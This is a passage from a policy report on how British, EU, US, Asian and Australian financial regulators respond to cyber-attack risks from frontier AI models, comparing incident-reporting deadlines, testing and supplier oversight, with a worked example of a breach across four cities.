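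### Who can use frontier models for defence

The Bank of England expects frontier AI to improve cyber defence but also to increase the "sophistication and impact" of attacks, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). Banks can use frontier AI to improve their defences only if they have access to the models. When Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April 2026, the only bank among its launch partners was JPMorganChase, which is American.

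By July some financial firms in Britain also had access to advanced models. That month the Bank launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which brings these firms together with the regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. Members exchange information about new threats and ways to use the models for defence. Among the authorities, AISI has had the best-documented access, but its tests measure the models' capabilities rather than search banks' systems for flaws.

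A forum for firms that already have access to the models could widen the gap between them and other firms. A small building society can learn from the observations the FCA published in September, but it may not have the models or specialists to act on them.

Security work at large firms gives smaller ones some protection. If a large bank finds a flaw in a widely used product and reports it, the maker can issue a patch for every customer. But the large bank won't notice if a building society has left a database open to the internet. Attackers who get into a small firm may also be able to reach its business partners, and the failure of several small firms at once could damage confidence in other firms.

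Access to the models has become less of an obstacle since April, because Anthropic has opened its best models to more security professionals and even a small firm can afford to run an open-weight one. The shortage of skilled staff may last longer. A team shared by many small firms would probably help them more than separate subscriptions to a frontier model.

### What the authorities will probably do next

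The authorities have announced tests and consultations but no plan for binding rules on AI-driven attacks, so the probabilities below are inferences from what they have done to date.

| Possible step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The regulators publish final cyber guidance by the end of 2027 | 90% | Their consultation closes on 26 February 2027, and the draft adds no new rules |
| The Bank runs the stress test with a frontier AI scenario in 2027 | 90% | It has publicly committed to do so |
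| The Treasury designates at least one more supplier by the end of 2027 | 85% | It named two groups in 2026 and calls the programme a rolling one |
| The Treasury designates a specialist AI developer by the end of 2027 | 15% | The process takes about six months, and evidence of dependence on one developer is thin |
| A binding PRA or FCA rule specifically on AI-driven attacks takes effect by the end of 2027 | 5% | The regulators prefer guidance, and new rules normally take more than a year |

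An AI developer is more likely to be designated a critical third party in 2028. From March 2027, the rules in the Bank of England's *PS7/26* (2026) will require firms to report serious incidents and their important arrangements with suppliers. The regulators will then see more clearly how many firms rely on the same developer. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators also want comments by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervising critical third parties.

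The Bank may also test for risks other than cyber attacks. In October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

A new binding rule would probably take more than a year to come into force. The regulators proposed the incident-reporting rules in December 2024, and firms must follow them from March 2027, 27 months later. The rules for critical third parties took 13 months. If the 2027 stress test exposed a serious gap and the regulators proposed a rule in January 2028, it would take effect between February 2029 and April 2030 on similar timelines. But the PRA and FCA can make rules without consultation if the delay would be harmful.

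The event most likely to make the regulators write new rules is an attack that stops payments at several firms that had followed the guidance. If the firms had ignored the guidance, the regulators could punish them under the existing rules and argue that no new ones were needed. A stress test could also lead to new rules if many firms missed their impact tolerances or relied on the same backup. The FPC could then recommend a rule, and the PRA and FCA would have to adopt it or explain publicly why they disagreed.

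If an outage at an AI developer disrupted several banks, that developer would be much more likely to be designated. The same would be true if Washington again cut off foreign users from a model and banks had come to depend on it for important services. Evidence that smaller firms were not acting on the guidance would strengthen the case for minimum standards, especially if attackers had used those firms to reach larger ones.

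The first binding rules would probably require firms to keep an up-to-date list of internet-facing systems, be able to protect them before a patch is ready, and prove that they can recover when other firms need the same help. A fixed deadline for patches is less likely, since the regulators have seen how quickly AI can make such a deadline obsolete.

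## How financial regulators abroad handle the same risk

The EU already has the detailed, binding technology rules that British financial regulators have avoided. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and the European Central Bank (ECB) relied on the act in July 2026 when telling large banks to plan for AI-driven attacks. Regulators in the United States, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia also enforce binding cyber security rules, which apply whether or not an attacker uses AI, but most of what authorities there have published on frontier AI is advice. An international bank will notice the differences most when it has to report a breach, because one regulator expects a report within an hour and another allows three days.

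### What DORA requires

DORA covers about 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies and crypto exchanges, with lighter rules for the smallest. These firms follow DORA in place of most of NIS2. Because DORA is an EU regulation, it took effect without national parliaments having to pass their own laws.

Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* explains that a firm's board must approve a framework for managing technology risk. EU technical standards set out the detailed requirements. For example, a firm must scan the systems behind its critical or important functions for flaws at least once a week. It must also set deadlines for installing patches, but it can decide how long they are.

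The firm classifies each incident by measures such as the number of customers affected, the length of the disruption and the loss of data. If the incident is "major", the firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the firm recognises only after those 24 hours that the incident is major, it has four hours from then. It must send an update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the update.

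Most firms must test their important systems every year. Authorities also select larger firms for threat-led penetration testing, which simulates an attack on live systems, much like Britain's CBEST. These tests normally take place every three years, a long interval for a threat that changes so quickly, but authorities can order them more often.

Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, which must include certain terms, such as rights to inspect the supplier and end the contract. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the regulation of banking, insurance and markets, also designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg, all of which British regulators also oversee. The others include IBM, SAP, Accenture and Deutsche Telekom.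 As in Britain, the list included no specialist AI developer.

Unlike their British counterparts, the European authorities can impose financial penalties on a designated supplier. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, it can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €73 billion, the maximum would be:

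€73 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 = €2 million a day, or about €365 million over six months

The supplier cannot incur this penalty merely by rejecting the authorities' recommendations. If it rejects them, regulators can as a last resort order banks to stop using it, which would be as hard to carry out as a British ban.

### What the ECB asked banks to do

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Buch, the head of its supervisory board, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July and asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The letter went to 110 institutions, according to *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (The Star, 2026).

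Each plan had to name concrete measures, the people responsible, the resources and the dates. The ECB wanted banks to start with internet-facing systems, patch faster and in larger volumes, get better at detecting intruders, and check whether suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, it wanted them to replace obsolete technology and rehearse recovering from faster and broader attacks than they had planned for. Buch also told them to deal promptly with weaknesses supervisors had already found, including those from a 2024 stress test. An annex suggested that banks consider whether the new threat should affect their lending policies, presumably because a borrower that loses its computer systems may be unable to repay.

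Most of this matches what the British authorities had asked for in their joint statement of May, which the ECB included in a list of useful guidance. The main difference is that British firms received general advice, while each euro-area bank had to submit a document to its supervisory team by a fixed date. The ECB tied its letter to existing duties under DORA rather than creating new law, and it can impose binding measures on a bank that neglects those duties.

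To free up technical staff, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting some inspections. On 9 November it was still assessing the plans and intended to share examples of good practice, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

Many banks started from a weak position. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The 92 per cent figure alone does not mean that most banks are easy to break into, because a deficiency can be minor and a thorough supervisor finds more of them than a lax one. The scores are more worrying because they reflect the supervisors' judgement of how serious the problems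 are.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) looks for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In June 2026 it raised its assessment of system-wide cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July it published a formal warning. Authorities that receive an ESRB recommendation must follow it or explain why they have not, but a warning carries no such duty.

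The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) explains how faster discovery of software flaws could harm the whole financial system. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker about 90 days to write a patch before they publish the flaw. A frontier model can write an exploit in minutes or hours, and it also finds more flaws. Banks must then either leave some flaws open while they test patches, or test less and risk crashing their own systems. If many banks face that choice in the same week, attacks and faulty updates could disrupt several of them at once.

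The ESRB also described three imbalances. Attackers can adopt new models more freely than banks, which must keep services running and follow regulations. Large banks can afford specialists that small ones cannot. The leading AI developers are outside the EU, so European banks depend on decisions made elsewhere. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU timely access to new models, and warned that giving access to only some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

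The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) expects AI to help attackers more at first, but to strengthen defences over the next few years. The evidence for that order is mixed. The ESRB wrote that frontier models can execute "full-scale cyber-attacks" autonomously, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests of this ability used simulated networks with no active defenders. The ESRB's point about patching is better supported, since Anthropic and its partners had found flaws faster than people could fix them.

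The European Supervisory Authorities backed the ESRB's warning and are working with national regulators to clarify what they expect of firms under existing law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

### The United States

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees banks with a national charter. A binding rule requires a bank to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident. A supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt services for four hours or more. The agencies can also examine certain services that suppliers provide to banks, according to the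 OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Unlike British and EU authorities, they don't have to designate a supplier first.

After the Mythos disclosure, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). The article's sources insisted that the pause did not mean less oversight, because examiners were still discussing cyber security with the banks. The OCC was also trying out Mythos. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said he thought the bank had hundreds of people working full time on the problem.

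The pause has a practical justification, since the people who answer examiners' questions are often the ones who would fix the flaws. But it leaves regulators with less independent evidence of whether banks are fixing them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-driven risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wants boards to take an active role in preventing incidents but believes oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*.

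Examinations create their own security risk because they produce detailed records of each bank's weaknesses. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had read emails containing sensitive information about banks. The three agencies now plan to review the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if the agencies themselves suffer a breach. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, pointed out that nobody can enforce that promise, while the banks' own 36-hour deadline is law. The ECB faces a similar risk now that it holds its largest banks' plans for improving their defences.

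In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in lending, payments, fraud detection and other work. The framework covers cyber security and operational resilience, but it is mainly about banks' own use of AI rather than attacks on them. It does not create a new rule for banks.

The US Treasury has mainly acted as a coordinator, as when Bessent met the heads of large banks in April. One of its offices also shares threat information with regulators and security agencies.

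New York's Department of Financial Services has stricter and more specific rules than the federal agencies. Its cyber security regulation, Part 500, binds the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. They must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, test their systems for weaknesses every year, and have their chief executive and security chief sign an annual compliance statement. In May 2026 the department published two letters, one on frontier AI and the other on periods of heightened cyber threat. Neither created a new rule, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), but the department told firms to check whether their programmes were still adequate.

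The letters carry more weight than ordinary advice because Part 500 requires a firm to update its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially alters its cyber risk. Once the regulator has written that frontier AI may materially alter that risk, a firm will find it hard to justify keeping its old assessment.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act also let the state's financial regulator write and enforce rules for large frontier AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). The regulator could therefore learn from a developer that a model has a dangerous ability and warn the banks it supervises. The PRA and FCA have no comparable power over developers.

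### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has some of the strictest limits. A bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering an incident that severely affects its operations or its service to customers, and explain the root cause within 14 days. Each critical system may have a total of no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. The bank in the earlier British example cut its recovery time to 22 hours, within the 24-hour tolerance it had chosen, but the same recovery would break Singapore's binding four-hour limit.

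In 2023, after repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred the bank from making non-essential technology changes or taking on new business ventures for six months.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued a non-binding advisory on frontier AI in 2026, and the ECB recommended it to the banks it supervises. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI in November 2025, but they mostly deal with how financial firms manage the AI they use.

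Hong Kong's main change in 2026 was a law on critical infrastructure that took effect on 1 January. It covers organisations the authorities designate in eight sectors, including banking, and applies to attacks of every kind. Designated operators must report serious incidents within 12 hours and other security incidents within 48. The government does not publish their names, to avoid helping attackers choose targets.

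The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) gave banks until 31 May 2026 to become operationally resilient under guidance that resembles the British rules on impact tolerances. The guidance is not law, but the HKMA can consider a bank's failure to follow it when deciding whether the bank should keep its licence. The HKMA also runs a sandbox in which banks test generative AI, including as a defence against deepfake fraud.

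Australia's banking and insurance regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), sets binding standards. For each critical operation, a bank must set the longest outage it will tolerate, the most data it will accept losing and the minimum service it will keep running. British rules require only the first of these limits. The bank must tell APRA within 24 hours if a disruption exceeds the limits it has set, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of a material security incident.

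APRA also requires a firm to report within ten business days when it finds a material security weakness that it does not expect to fix promptly. This rule predates frontier AI, but AI tools can create repair backlogs, and the reports could show APRA that a bank was falling behind before any attack. Australia's cyber intelligence agency has also published non-binding advice on frontier models.

### The regulators compared

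The table shows the position on 6 December 2026. The deadlines are for the first report of a serious incident.

| Place | Legal form | Incident deadline | Testing | Supplier oversight | Action specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Binding rules on outcomes, with guidance | Promptly; 4 hours for major payment incidents; new rules from March 2027 | Firms test against their own tolerances; CBEST for large firms | Direct, for nine designated suppliers | Non-binding statement and practices; stress test in 2027 |
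| EU | Binding and detailed (DORA) | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Every year; simulated attacks every three years for selected firms | Direct, for 19 suppliers on the first list | Action plans from 110 banks, based on DORA |
| US federal agencies | Binding rules and guidance | 36 hours after the bank determines that the incident is serious | Examinations, some of them paused in 2026 | Agencies can examine suppliers' services to banks | Framework for examiners on banks' own AI |
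| New York | Binding and detailed (Part 500) | 72 hours | Penetration tests every year | Through the duties of licensed firms | Non-binding letter of May 2026 |
| Singapore | Binding notices, with guidelines | 1 hour | Guidelines suggest yearly penetration tests of internet-facing systems | Mainly through banks | Non-binding advisory from the cyber agency |
| Hong Kong | Law for designated operators; guidance for banks | 12 hours for designated operators | Simulated attacks for banks at higher risk | Mainly through banks | Sandbox for testing AI |
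| Australia | Binding standards | 24 hours if a disruption exceeds tolerance; 72 hours for a security incident | Regular tests that reflect the threat | Mainly through banks, which give APRA a list of important suppliers | Non-binding advice from the cyber agency |

### A worked case: one breach in four cities

Suppose a banking group has its parent company in London, a subsidiary in Frankfurt that the ECB supervises, and branches in New York and Singapore. The New York branch has a state licence, and the Federal Reserve is its main federal regulator.

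At 09:00 London time on a Monday in winter, a gang locks the payment system that all four offices share, and staff notice immediately. It is 10:00 in Frankfurt, 04:00 in New York and 17:00 in Singapore. At 11:00 London time, managers confirm that the gang has also copied customer records from every office. They conclude that the attack meets each country's legal test for a serious incident.

| Latest time (London) | Who must receive it | What is due |
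|---|---|---|
| Monday, as soon as possible | PRA and FCA | Notice under the general duty of openness |
| Monday 10:00 | MAS | First notice, one hour after discovery |
| Monday 13:00 | FCA | First report of a major payment incident, four hours after detection |
| Monday 15:00 | BaFin, the German regulator, which passes it to the ECB | First DORA report, four hours after classification |
| Tuesday 23:00 | Federal Reserve | Notice, 36 hours after the bank's determination |
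| Thursday 11:00 | New York Department of Financial Services | Notice, 72 hours after the bank's determination |
| Thursday 11:00 | UK Information Commissioner and the data protection authority in Hesse, Frankfurt's state | Report of the stolen personal data, 72 hours after the bank became aware of the theft |
| Thursday 15:00 | BaFin | DORA update, 72 hours after the first report |
| Thursday 16:00 | Singapore's data protection commission | Report of the stolen personal data, by the end of the third day |
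| Monday, two weeks later | MAS | Analysis of the root cause |
| About a month after the update | BaFin | Final DORA report |

The deadline in Singapore passes an hour before the managers finish their assessment, so the bank must send its first notice when it knows little more than that payments have stopped. Someone in Singapore must also be available at the end of the working day. The bank could not leave the American notices to New York staff without waking them. A central team with every regulator's contact details and form would avoid most of these problems.

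The Federal Reserve's deadline depends on when the bank decides that the incident is serious. If the managers responsible for New York waited until 09:00 local time to decide, the deadline would move to 02:00 on Wednesday in London, three hours later than in the table. The deadline in Singapore would not move, because it runs from discovery. If the bank paid a ransom, it would also have to tell the New York department within 24 hours of the payment.

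These differences also affect other banks. If the gang can use the same flaw elsewhere within six hours, the authorities in London, Frankfurt and Singapore will have heard about the first attack by then, but the Federal Reserve might not hear from the bank for another 32 hours. American banks would get an earlier warning only if the bank reported early or a foreign regulator passed the information on.

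The first reports may also contradict one another, because the bank learns more between Monday morning and Thursday. It should keep one dated record of what it knew at each point, so that it can explain why it gave regulators in New York and Singapore different estimates of how many customers were affected.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) tries to reduce such differences. Its members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies, but it cannot bind any of them. In April 2025 it published FIRE, a common format for incident reports that regulators can choose to adopt. A shared format would let the bank in the example enter most facts once, but it would not change any deadline.

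Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August 2026. He considered cyber risk the most immediate danger posed by frontier AI, and called on governments to support the safe release and deployment of models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026). Financial regulators have little power over model releases, so he was asking other parts of government to act, in Britain and elsewhere.

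According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey asked financial firms to improve how they handle flaws and respond to incidents, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal". That means starting with empty machines and trusting nothing attackers might have altered, including the operating system. It takes longer than restoring a backup onto existing machines, and a bank can do it only if it has kept clean copies of its software and data out of attackers' reach.

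Bailey's call to prepare for disruption at several firms at once resembles a worst case in the British government's risk register, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. In that scenario, attackers overwrite data on financial institutions' hard drives and recovery takes years. Customers might then doubt their account balances and withdraw their money. Martin also noted that software makers were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. As of early September, the letter's warning was therefore based on what models had done in tests and in a few incidents.

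In mid-May, Anthropic was still preparing the Mythos briefing that Bailey had requested, according to *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. A briefing could explain the kind of weakness to look for to authorities in countries whose banks had no access to the model. It could not replace access, because a bank needs to search its own systems. The FSB did not mention the briefing when it announced the August letter.

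In October Bailey wrote to the G20 again and presented the FSB's final "sound practices" for the responsible adoption of AI (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). The practices cover AI that financial firms use themselves. The FSB plans to keep working on the subject in 2027. National regulators were also increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

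### Detailed rules or required outcomes

Every system in the table uses both detailed and outcome-based rules. A detailed rule specifies what a bank must do, such as scan its systems every week. An outcome-based rule sets a result, such as restoring payments before customers suffer intolerable harm, and lets the bank decide how to achieve it. The EU and New York rely more on detailed rules, while the UK relies more on outcome-based ones.

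Detailed rules help firms that have few specialists, because they can follow a list. They also help these firms bargain with suppliers, so a small German bank can tell a large cloud company that EU law requires an inspection clause in their contract. Detailed rules make supervision easier too, because checking whether a bank ran its weekly scan takes less time and expertise than judging whether its whole defence is adequate.

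The weakness of detail is that it goes out of date. If a flaw becomes public at a random moment, a bank that scans once a week will wait on average:

168 hours ÷ 2 = 84 hours

Attackers who need six hours to exploit the flaw would then have a lead of more than three days, even though the bank had followed the scanning rule. DORA also contains general duties to manage risk, so the bank could not rely on the weekly scan as a complete defence. But a firm with a limited budget will often do only what the list requires.

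Changing such a rule is slow. The European Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and it took effect 52 months later. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept growing at the rate AISI measured, it would double ten times in another 52 months. The EU can amend the technical standards faster than the law itself, but that still takes months. By comparison, the British authorities issued their joint statement 38 days after Anthropic disclosed Mythos, and the ECB sent its letter after 91 days.

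Rules on outcomes last longer because they do not depend on how an attack works. However, British banks set their own impact tolerances, so a bank can choose a generous limit unless its supervisor objects. Singapore avoids this problem by setting the limit itself, at four hours of downtime. Planned downtime does not count, so banks still have time to install patches. The disadvantage is that the same limit applies to every critical system, and a bank under pressure to meet it might reconnect a system before it is sure the attackers have gone.

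The available evidence does not show that either approach makes banks safer. The ECB found deficiencies at most of its banks after more than a year of DORA, and the Bank of England's simulated attacks found basic gaps at firms under British rules. These results cannot be properly compared because the authorities used different tests.

Because the threat changes every month, the most durable approach is probably to combine a fixed limit on disruption, short reporting deadlines, and technical advice that regulators can revise without new legislation. The ECB's request for action plans sets a date by which each bank must show what it intends to do, which British guidance does not. The PRA could ask for similar plans under its existing powers. But they would be of little use unless supervisors had the time to read them and the authority to insist on changes. For the same reason, the American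 pause in examinations is a greater risk under outcome-based rules than under a checklist.
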